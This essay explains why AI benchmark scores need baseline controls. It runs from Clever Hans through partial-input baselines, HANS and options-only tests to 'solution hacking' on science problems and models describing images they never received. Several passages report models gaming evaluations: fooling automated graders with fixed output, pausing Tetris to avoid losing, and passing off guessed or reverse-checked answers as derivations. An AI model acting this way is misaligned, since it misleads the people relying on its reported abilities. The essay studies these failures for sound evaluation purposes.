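# Baseline controls for claimed cognitive capabilities: why a benchmark result must first beat a tuned heuristic

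## What a benchmark score can show and what a baseline rules out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence systems and to support broader claims, such as that a system understands images or can work out what another person believes. A baseline control is a check on such a claim. Researchers run the same tasks on a second solver that they know lacks the claimed ability. If it scores about as high as the system did, the benchmark result gives little reason to think the system has that ability.

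### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse named Hans who appeared to read, spell, count, do fractions, name musical notes and know the calendar. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping with a forefoot. Von Osten had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and number charts, much as he might have taught a child, and the horse answered some strangers correctly even when his owner was away. This made a simple circus trick seem unlikely. In September thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the performances and reported that they had found no tricks. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, though the report hadn't said so.

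Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive experiments that autumn and described them in *Clever Hans* (1911). A horse that can add needs no help from the person asking, so Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials if not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference.

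The horse was getting information from the questioner, so Pfungst used large blinders to test whether it came through sight. Hans got 89% of answers right in the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, but only two right in the 35 where he couldn't. Pfungst kept another 11 trials separate because he couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. In an earlier test with smaller blinders, Hans strained to look around them, which left 39 of 108 trials unclear. He got 72% of those unclear trials right. Von Osten counted unclear trials as trials without sight. By that count, Hans would have been right in about half the trials where he supposedly couldn't see the questioner, and it would have seemed that he didn't need to.

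Hans was responding to small movements that his questioners made without knowing it. After setting a problem, a questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up with a barely visible movement, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by using the cue to make Hans give wrong answers. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, held still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort came out the same way.

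Von Osten went on exhibiting Hans. In his introduction to the book, Stumpf complains that spectators who had learned exactly which movements to look for kept reporting that Hans was not responding to them. Pfungst thought Hans could neither read nor count, but he was more careful about animals in general. He wrote that nobody had proved that animals have conceptual thought, and that nobody had yet proposed a suitable way of finding out.

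### The same parts in a benchmark

Benchmark studies have the same parts as Pfungst's experiments. A *capability claim* is a statement that a system can do a kind of cognitive work, not only that it reached some score. Von Osten claimed that Hans could calculate. The *target mechanism* is the process that a test is meant to require, in this case adding two numbers. A *shortcut* is a pattern in the test that yields right answers without the target mechanism. Hans kept tapping until the questioner's head went up. This worked because of *label leakage*, in which information about the correct answer reaches the solver by an unintended route.

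*Ablation* means removing an input or an internal component to see whether performance depends on it. The blinders were an ablation, and the small pair shows that an ablation can mislead when it removes the input only partly. A *discriminating condition* is a test condition in which the target mechanism and a rival explanation predict different results. When the questioner knew that the answer was seven, a horse that could add and a horse that watched the questioner's head would both tap seven times, so those trials could not distinguish the two explanations, however many were run. Trials in which the questioner did not know the answer were discriminating because the two horses would be expected to respond differently.

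People overlook the need for such a condition because a human would need the ability to pass the test. Fodor (2025) objects to this reasoning in *Line Goes Up?*, noting that humans need intelligence for chess, theorem proving and quiz shows, but machines without general intelligence have managed all three. Researchers therefore need to establish separately for each kind of solver that a test measures what it is said to measure, which psychologists call *construct validity*.

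By 2020 machine learning had accumulated so many Hans-like cases that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered them into a general account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. Another detected pneumonia on X-rays partly by identifying which hospital had taken the picture. In the paper's own toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could have used shape, the number of white pixels, or location, because the training pictures always had stars in the top right or bottom left. Any of these rules would do well on test pictures drawn the same way as the training pictures. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues call a learned rule that fails when conditions change a "shortcut", and the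 pattern in the data that makes it work a "shortcut opportunity". They also adapted a 1903 maxim by the psychologist Lloyd Morgan to machine learning, saying that researchers shouldn't credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. They added that networks may well acquire high-level abilities.

### The ladder of baselines

Pfungst could look for a shortcut by watching Clever Hans directly. Researchers using a benchmark often don't know which shortcut to look for, so they measure how high a solver can score without the target mechanism. Such a solver is called a *baseline*, and baselines can be roughly ordered from weak to demanding.

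The weakest baseline is uniform chance, which is 25% on questions with four options. The next is always giving the most frequent answer. If 60% of the correct answers on a yes/no test are "yes", a solver that always says yes gets 60%, so a system that gets 58% does better than chance but worse than this baseline.

A *partial-input baseline* receives only part of each item. Much of the work on these baselines concerns natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained two copies of the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs. The copy given both sentences reached 91%. The copy given only the hypothesis reached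 70%, even though the answer is supposed to depend on the premise. Guessing gives 33%, so the hypothesis alone was enough to gain 37 of the 58 points by which the full model beat guessing.

A *tuned heuristic* is a baseline that researchers fit or optimise to score as high as it can without the target mechanism. Tuning can raise a baseline's score considerably. HellaSwag is a benchmark in which a system picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models prompted with only the answer options, and no question, got up to 70% on it. Training on the options alone raised this to 87%. On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, the trained solver got 93%, although the prompting results alone would have suggested that the cleaning had worked. The paper treats its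 own figures as lower bounds, since a better-tuned solver might score higher.

A *trivial agent* does nothing, or returns an empty or fixed answer. It is a baseline for tests in which a system must act or write freely. It can score well above zero on these tests, although people tend to assume that the chance score is zero because there are no options to guess among. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to avoid losing by pausing the game. Fodor describes a model that returned the same specially formatted text to every instruction and still fooled automated graders, including GPT-4, about 80% of the time.

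Beating any one of these baselines rules out that baseline's way of getting the score, but it doesn't show that the test is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a deliberately absurd dataset. They copied each SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different correct answer, and replaced the premise with that answer ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction"). A baseline that gets only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, because identical inputs have conflicting answers, so its score gives no sign of a shortcut. A model that gets both sentences scores 100% by reading the leaked answer from the premise.

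A premise-only baseline might catch that problem, but neither single-sentence baseline can catch the one in a second version of the dataset, where each sentence contains a code word and only the two words together give away the answer. Real data have milder versions of the problem. On SNLI, a baseline that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise, which looks useless to a human reader, raised this to 74.6%. With that noun, the baseline solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard because the hypothesis-only baseline missed them.

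### How much a score counts, and against what

The likelihood ratio is a standard way to measure how strongly a score supports one hypothesis about how a system produced it over another. It is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. According to the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, as paraphrased in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), data support the first hypothesis over the second whenever this ratio is above 1. On this view, evidence is always comparative. Some philosophers and statisticians would go no further than such comparisons, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls likelihoodism.

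Suppose a system answers 100 independent questions with four options each and gets 70 right. Suppose also that a system with the capability would get each question right with probability 0.75, while a guesser would manage 0.25. Each right answer is then three times as probable under the capability as under guessing (0.75 / 0.25), and each wrong answer is a third as probable (0.25 / 0.75). Seventy factors of 3 and thirty factors of 1/3 multiply out to

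3⁷⁰ × (1/3)³⁰ = 3⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

in favour of the capability. Guessing is finished as an explanation.

Now keep the score and change the rival. Somebody builds a tuned heuristic which lacks the capability and gets each question right with probability 0.68. Each right answer now favours the capability by a factor of only 0.75 / 0.68, about 1.10, and each wrong answer counts against it by a factor of 0.25 / 0.32, about 0.78. So the ratio is

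(0.75 / 0.68)⁷⁰ × (0.25 / 0.32)³⁰ ≈ 0.58

which is slightly *against* the capability. The system still got 70 out of 100. Ten billion billion to one has turned into a faint lean the other way, and the only thing that changed is what the capability had to beat.

Assuming a different accuracy for a system with the capability would not make the score much stronger evidence. Even the most favourable figure one could pick after the fact, exactly 70%, gives a ratio of about 1.1 over the heuristic. More questions of the same kind help only slowly. If the system has the capability and gets 75% of questions right, it takes five or six questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 over guessing, and about 250 to reach the same odds over the heuristic.

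A discriminating condition is far cheaper. Imagine 20 new questions, built so that the heuristic usually points to a wrong option and a system relying on it would be right only 10% of the time. Let the system get 14 of them, the same 70% as before. If the capability still predicts 75%, the ratio comes to roughly 800 million to one in its favour. (Totals hide a good deal here, incidentally: two solvers with 70 points each may have earned them on quite different questions, so comparing them item by item can tell more than comparing sums.)

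Real benchmarks won't provide figures this clean. The calculation treats the questions as independent, but Fodor points to evidence that models' results on questions from the same benchmark are often highly correlated. If so, 100 questions carry less information than 100 independent trials. Capability claims also seldom include a predicted score, so someone has to choose the 75%. Finally, Hacking came to doubt that a ratio of a given size means the same amount of evidence in every application. The 2022 paper argues that this problem can be fixed, but until it is, 10¹⁹ is best read as "overwhelming" and not as a quantity to compare with ratios from other fields.

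### A shortcut that is available and a shortcut in use

When a heuristic matches a system's score, the score no longer supports the capability claim. A likelihood ratio of 0.58 doesn't refute the claim, though. Someone who started at even odds between the capability and the heuristic would still give the capability a 37% probability, and anyone with independent reasons for believing in the capability keeps those reasons. The heuristic shows that the test can be solved by a shortcut, but because it is a different solver, it doesn't prove that the system uses that shortcut.

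Srikanth and Rudinger illustrate this with a thought experiment. A person trained on examples that contain giveaways, but lack the part the task is really about, can learn only the giveaways. If trained on the complete examples, the same person may learn to do the task properly.

They then tested whether this had happened with RoBERTa. From the test data they picked items that a simple solver already got right (either RoBERTa without the premise, or a model that only counted words and short phrases). They rewrote each premise so that the correct answer changed, and left the hypothesis alone. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis; in the edited one she is riding through the middle of the Sahara. A model that ignores premises would give the same answer as before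 and be wrong. The full model, without any retraining, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, against 16% for a word-counting model that also received both sentences. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible changes of answer, but only 42% for the change from "neutral" to "entailment", so the giveaways, or something else, still affected its answers. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model *might* be ignoring what matters but not that it does.

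That experiment tested one model on two datasets from the same family, with edits made by hand. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the edits and used ten datasets, which covered inference, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images. Their test swaps one part of an item, such as the premise, for the same part of a randomly chosen item. The two parts are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "true" or "false" should switch to "neutral". They define the model's attentiveness as the share of answers that change.

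They preferred swapping premises to deleting them, because a model that has never been given an item without a premise may behave oddly for that reason alone. Pfungst had dealt with the same worry by having Hans wear the blinders even in trials where he could see the questioner, so discomfort from the blinders couldn't explain the failures.

The result is less reassuring than Srikanth and Rudinger's. Some models relied on the shortcut, to an extent that depended mainly on the dataset. As the researchers put more worked examples into GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose but its attentiveness fell, a decline that the accuracy score alone would not have revealed.

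Finally, a baseline's success may itself involve some of the ability in question. A capable model given four answer options and no question could conceivably infer the question and then answer it, which takes knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined what models write when they reason from the options alone, and found superficial tricks in some cases and less objectionable strategies in others. Scores from *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, support this. Models did slightly worse on items that the toolkit flagged as containing a shortcut, and much better on items that they could answer from the options alone. If models could succeed without the question only by using shortcuts, their scores on the two groups should be much closer.

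## Reading tests answered from part of the text

Most of the partial-input baselines described so far are for natural language inference, in which a solver labels a hypothesis according to its relation to a premise. In one example, the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that there are at least three people on the dock must be true, so its label is "entailment". The hypothesis that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks is a "contradiction". The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family is "neutral", because the premise leaves this open.

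### Cues in the hypotheses

These sentences come from SNLI. Its makers gave photo captions to paid online workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' habits left patterns in the hypotheses. To write a true sentence, workers often made the caption vaguer, replacing a dog with an animal or an exact number with "at least" or "some". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For a false one, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or said the people in the photo were asleep. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length also varied with the label. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

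Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The guidelines for workers included an example about two dogs running through a field. The true hypothesis was about animals outdoors, the neutral one was about puppies running to catch a stick, and the false one was about the pets sitting on a couch.

To measure how much such cues helped, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most frequent answer. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most frequent answer. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifier had to combine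 many of them.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into "Easy" items, which fastText had got right, and "Hard" items, which it had got wrong, and ran three of the best systems of the day on both. The strongest, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On the first MultiNLI test set, it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard. The researchers concluded that the systems relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

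The split is weaker evidence for this than it looks. FastText scores zero on the Hard items by construction, so DIIN's 72.7% there must come from something fastText didn't have, which could be the premise or a subtler cue. A Hard score also leaves out the items that fastText gets right and the other system gets wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for the error in an agent's run, therefore reports both gains and losses against a simple predictor. On SNLI, DIIN gained roughly 24 points over fastText from Hard items and lost roughly 4 on Easy ones, for a net lead of nearly 20 points.

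Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the Easy items can create new cues. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. Some Easy items also test real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. The warning also applies to later benchmarks whose makers filter out items that a fitted model can solve.

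### Ten datasets, and what a failed baseline leaves open

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar check on ten datasets, using a neural network instead of fastText. They grouped the datasets by how each was made. In SNLI and MultiNLI, workers wrote the hypotheses. In five others, people mostly just labelled existing sentence pairs. The remaining three were "recast", or converted by a program from datasets for other language tasks.

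| Dataset | How it was made | Hypothesis only (%) | Most frequent answer (%) | Best system at the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written by workers | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | written by workers | 55.5 | 35.5 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | labelled by people | 66.6 | 60.0 | 77.3 |
| JOCI | labelled by people | 62.6 | 57.3 | none reported |
| ADD-1 | labelled by people | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
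| SICK | labelled by people | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | labelled by people | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
| SPR | recast | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| DPR | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

(The first two MultiNLI figures are from its development set, because its test answers weren't public.)

The hypothesis-only network beat always guessing the most frequent answer on six of the ten datasets. Its margin was widest where workers had written the hypotheses, but Poliak and colleagues saw no general rule about how a dataset's construction affects the margin. On the recast dataset SPR, the network also beat the best system that had used both the premise and the hypothesis.

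On the other four datasets the network simply gave the most frequent answer, but those datasets may still contain cues. Feng and colleagues showed with their code words that a baseline that sees one sentence can't detect a cue split between two. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in inference data, also notes that a near-chance score on part of the input doesn't guarantee that the data is free of cues.

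Real data also contain cues of this kind. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that appear in their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A solver could exploit this by checking for repeated words, without understanding either sentence. A hypothesis-only baseline would miss the cue because finding it requires both sentences.

### Tests built so that the heuristic fails

To test whether models use a cue, researchers usually write new items in which the cue points to the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for word overlap. A model might correctly infer the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", but only because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. That model would also wrongly infer it from "The actor was paid by the judge".

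McCoy and colleagues also suspected two narrower heuristics. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced." Under the second, a premise entails any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept." MultiNLI's training data did little to discourage such rules. The researchers counted 2,158 training items that fit the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation only in the premise, so a model could handle them by learning one extra rule.

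McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, has 10,000 items for each heuristic, and the heuristic gets half of them right. They generated the items from templates and tried to remove other reasons for failure. In their core vocabulary, any noun could plausibly go with any verb, so a model couldn't guess from plausibility. When an item depended on a particular use of a verb, they chose verbs that appeared in that use at least 50 times in the training data.

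Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time, did well on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the heuristics gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the heuristics gave the wrong one. BERT got 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as whether "The judge called the lawyer" implies that the lawyer called the judge. Guessing would have given about 50%. Scores near zero mean that the models kept giving the wrong answer the heuristics predict, which is much better evidence that they were using something like those heuristics than chance scores would have been.

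This result also limits what Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment can show. RoBERTa usually changed its answer when they edited the premise, which showed that it used the premise, but a model that checks for overlapping words does too.

BERT may have been capable of doing better on HANS than it did. Other researchers had found that it did well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues also found that adding HANS-like items to the training data made the failures less severe, so much of the problem seems to have been which strategies worked on the original training data.

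The other well-known case from 2019 is a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the solver picks which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, since the same reason would support the opposite claim if they all did.

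In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), BERT's best run scored 77% on this test, three points below people without training. The result surprised Niven and Kao because BERT had been given only 1,210 training examples and nothing that explained monopolies or search engines. In an earlier competition, only one system had exceeded 60%.

The word "not" was a useful cue. It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and picking that warrant was right 61% of the time. Given only the warrants, without the claim or reason, BERT still reached 71% in its best run. Adding the reason raised the best result by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains together to account for the six-point gap between 71% and BERT's best result on the full items, and concluded that cues explained all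 of BERT's performance.

This sum isn't very convincing. It uses the best of 20 runs for each score, so luck has a large effect, and the medians don't add up in the same way. BERT's median was 71% with the full item and 67.5% with the warrants alone, but only 57% with the warrants and reason, and 50% with the warrants and claim.

Their repaired test gives much stronger evidence. It adds a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right one, because the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim. A solver that looks only at the warrants will choose the same one both times and get exactly one right, while a solver that follows the argument should switch. BERT, still trained on the original kind of item, had a best score of 53% on the repaired test, down from 77%, and its mean and median were about 50%. Argument comprehension can therefore explain very little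 of this model's performance with this amount of training.

The repaired data still contained cues. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on items with negated claims, it scored above chance by exploiting patterns in how claims and warrants were paired, which a warrant-only baseline would not have revealed.

### Hypotheses written by language models

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small by today's standards and researchers trained each one on examples from the benchmark itself, so it could learn the benchmark's quirks. But language models now write many of the datasets that people used to write, so it matters whether these models leave the same cues.

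In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions, following the same instructions as SNLI's workers. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because too many of its hypotheses didn't fit their labels. They trained a BERT classifier on each collection, showing it only the hypotheses. It scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

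The models repeated themselves more than the workers did. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote the contradiction that they were swimming in a pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in over 10,000 of its contradictions, more than a fifth of them. Mistral often wrote that people were sitting on a bench.

The models' hypotheses shared some cues with the workers'. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on other human-written ones. The models also picked up words from the prompt. In Mistral's hypotheses, the words that signaled contradiction included "sitting" and "couch", as in the old example about the pets. Proebsting and Poliak showed that replacing the workers doesn't by itself remove the problem. They tested models from 2023 and didn't filter the output, so newer models or careful editing may do better.

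### Multiple-choice exams without the question

Multiple-choice tests had a similar weakness early on. In the Story Cloze task, a solver reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Poliak and colleagues recount that a simple classifier once achieved the best result on this task using only the style of the endings.

That classifier had been trained for the task, but *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that general-purpose language models don't need such training. Given a few worked examples and the answer options without the question, they scored significantly higher than always choosing the most frequent answer would in 11 of 12 cases. Larger models also tended to score higher. The paper recommends reporting options-only scores alongside ordinary ones, much as makers of visual benchmarks can report scores without the image.

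Larger models may do better because they are better at finding superficial cues, or because they know enough to work out what the question was. BenchMarker gives an example in which the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A solver would get the same mark whether it picked the soda can because it is the only drink, or noticed that the other three are hard to recycle, guessed that the question is about recycling, and answered that.

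The October 2025 study *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* looked for evidence of the second route in models that write out their reasoning. It tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate level). All the models scored well above chance without seeing the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

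Reasoning before answering raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (27 in the paper's introduction) when models saw both the question and the options, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. The most worrying result came from SuperGPQA, the hardest benchmark. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did about as well there without the question as with it, so their ordinary scores are weak evidence that they can answer the questions. With reasoning, they did clearly better when they had the question.

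The researchers then read 180 of the options-only explanations that three models had written for ARC. Some were superficial, such as one model's choice of 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated impossible options or tried to guess the question. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it got the item right and 9% if it got the item wrong. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

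This is a serious objection to treating every options-only success as a flaw in the test, but its force depends on the capability being claimed. Working out a missing science question from the answer options and answering it is some evidence that a model knows school science, but no evidence that it reads a passage or question and uses the content, because it was given neither.

A model may also have memorized the question in training. The study couldn't rule this out, though none of the guesses matched the original word for word. A model's written reasoning is also not a reliable record of how it got the answer. As a check, the researchers altered the options in 42 items that the models had solved, for instance by duplicating the right answer. Every time, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. The researchers treat the explanations as "soft evidence", which seems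 about right.

The *BenchMarker* toolkit separates shortcuts from cases where models infer the missing question. Three strong models answer each item from its options alone, then guess the question. The toolkit counts the item as having a shortcut only if the models got it right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the second condition cut the apparent shortcut rate from 83% to 6%. Shortcuts were still common in some of the 12 benchmarks the toolkit audited, including SocialIQA (23%) and HellaSwag (31%).

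The drop on TruthfulQA should be read with care. Getting the question right doesn't prove that the model used it to choose the answer, because the prompt asks for the answer first. A model could pick an option for a bad reason and then work out a suitable question. It could also have memorised the item, and the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The method can also err in the other direction, by counting a model as using a shortcut when it sensibly rules out three false statements without guessing the question. The AI judge that compares the questions agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Nishant Balepur and Rachel Rudinger worked on both this audit and the 2025 study, so the audit isn't independent confirmation.

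BenchMarker's rate for HellaSwag is 31%, far below the 87% that the trained options-only solver scored. The solver's score measures how well a solver can do without the question, while BenchMarker's rate estimates how many items strong models solve without either seeing the question or recovering it. On GoldenSwag, the cleaned-up subset, BenchMarker's rate is 34%, so it too gives no sign that the cleaning removed the shortcuts.

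Other repairs had side effects too. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by language models. According to the audit, the share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, the right answer to a question about how much an element's atomic number changes is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option, which means the same thing.

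Shortcuts may matter less for comparing models than this suggests. Removing the flagged items left the ranking of ten models unchanged, while removing badly written items moved some models by up to two places. But a stable ranking doesn't support a claim about any one model's capability, since all ten could be using the same shortcuts.

### Right answers by search and guessing

Partial-input baselines hide part of the input, so they can't catch a solver that reads the whole question and still avoids the work the question was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for this in science problems by examining the solutions. They call it "solution hacking". Their examples include trying numbers until one fits, extending a pattern from a few cases, and recalling a plausible formula at the step where the problem calls for a derivation.

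They ask three questions to decide whether a method bypasses the ability a problem targets. Does the shortcut replace a step the problem was meant to test, or only an incidental value? Does it replace the targeted ability, or is it one of several methods experts would accept? Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions? The same technique can therefore pass in one problem and fail in another. Testing candidate roots of an equation is acceptable if the search covers every possibility and trial is an accepted method. Recalling an answer and checking it against one condition is not acceptable if other answers would also fit that condition.

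Their main example shows how hard these judgements can be. The task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root at about 200,162 and found the six primes by testing nearby odd numbers. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack under all three questions, partly because the model checked only that its candidates gave the right product. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. Whether the model bypassed the target depends entirely on whether the problem was meant to test something other than finding the primes.

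Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics or chemistry label 300 solutions without knowing what an earlier AI judge had decided. The experts called 35.2% of them hacks. Only one expert labelled each solution and later reviewed the label, so agreement between experts wasn't measured. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labels to refine a panel of three AI judges and kept the rest for testing. The judges see the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer, and they decide by majority vote. If one of the judges is the model that wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the solution counts as a hack only if the other two both call it one.

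The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. It found 61.2% of the hacks the experts identified, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% to olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Of the answers to the hard problems that had counted as correct, between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) were hacks. Excluding the hacks changed the order of the leading models. GPT-5.5 had the highest ordinary accuracy of the eleven, at 48.1%, but fell to 38.0%, behind Kimi K3 at 41.7% and Gemini at 40.4%.

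Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms. That was on the 300 labelled solutions, where hacks were common. With the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. The 2.2% hack rate on easy problems suggests that the panel makes far fewer false alarms there, which would mean its error rates change with the material. The overall rise in hack rates with difficulty is more reliable than the exact figure for any one model.

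Newer models mostly hacked less than older ones from the same company. In a separate comparison with a fixed judge for each family, the rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three Gemini versions. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over its first three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the fourth.

A model that used a shortcut might still have been able to solve the problem properly. To test this, Ren and colleagues told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline problems they couldn't solve rigorously. Under the strictest version of this instruction, the hack rate on the hard problems fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, ordinary accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. If the models had been able to derive the answers they had previously hacked, the share of answers that were both correct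 and properly derived should have risen. It fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the instruction also seems to have led them to decline some problems they could solve.

In competition mathematics, by contrast, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct and properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had been taking shortcuts on at least some problems they could solve without them.

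## Chest X-ray questions answered without the X-ray

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems understand chest X-rays, using about 696,000 four-option questions. The best of the eight models tested, Google's MedGemma, got 83.8% right on a sample of 200 cases. Three radiology residents (doctors training in the field) got 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Pal and colleagues called this the first time that AI had consistently outdone experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

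The comparison supports that claim only if a solver can't do as well without the X-rays. In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford tested this condition in *Mirage* by asking the questions from ReXVQA and six other visual benchmarks without the images.

### Six benchmarks with the images removed

The team first asked models 200 open-ended questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. They called an answer a mirage if the model described the missing picture without expressing doubt. The leading models did this more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a missing crowd photograph. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

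Asadi and colleagues then ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. The prompts stayed the same, so they still included an instruction to answer from the image when there was none. Without the visual input, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and tended to be highest on the medical ones.

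These shares are scores without the images divided by scores with them, so lucky guesses count as retained ability. For VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, the team used only yes/no questions. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would score about 50% on those questions, which is 67% of its original accuracy.

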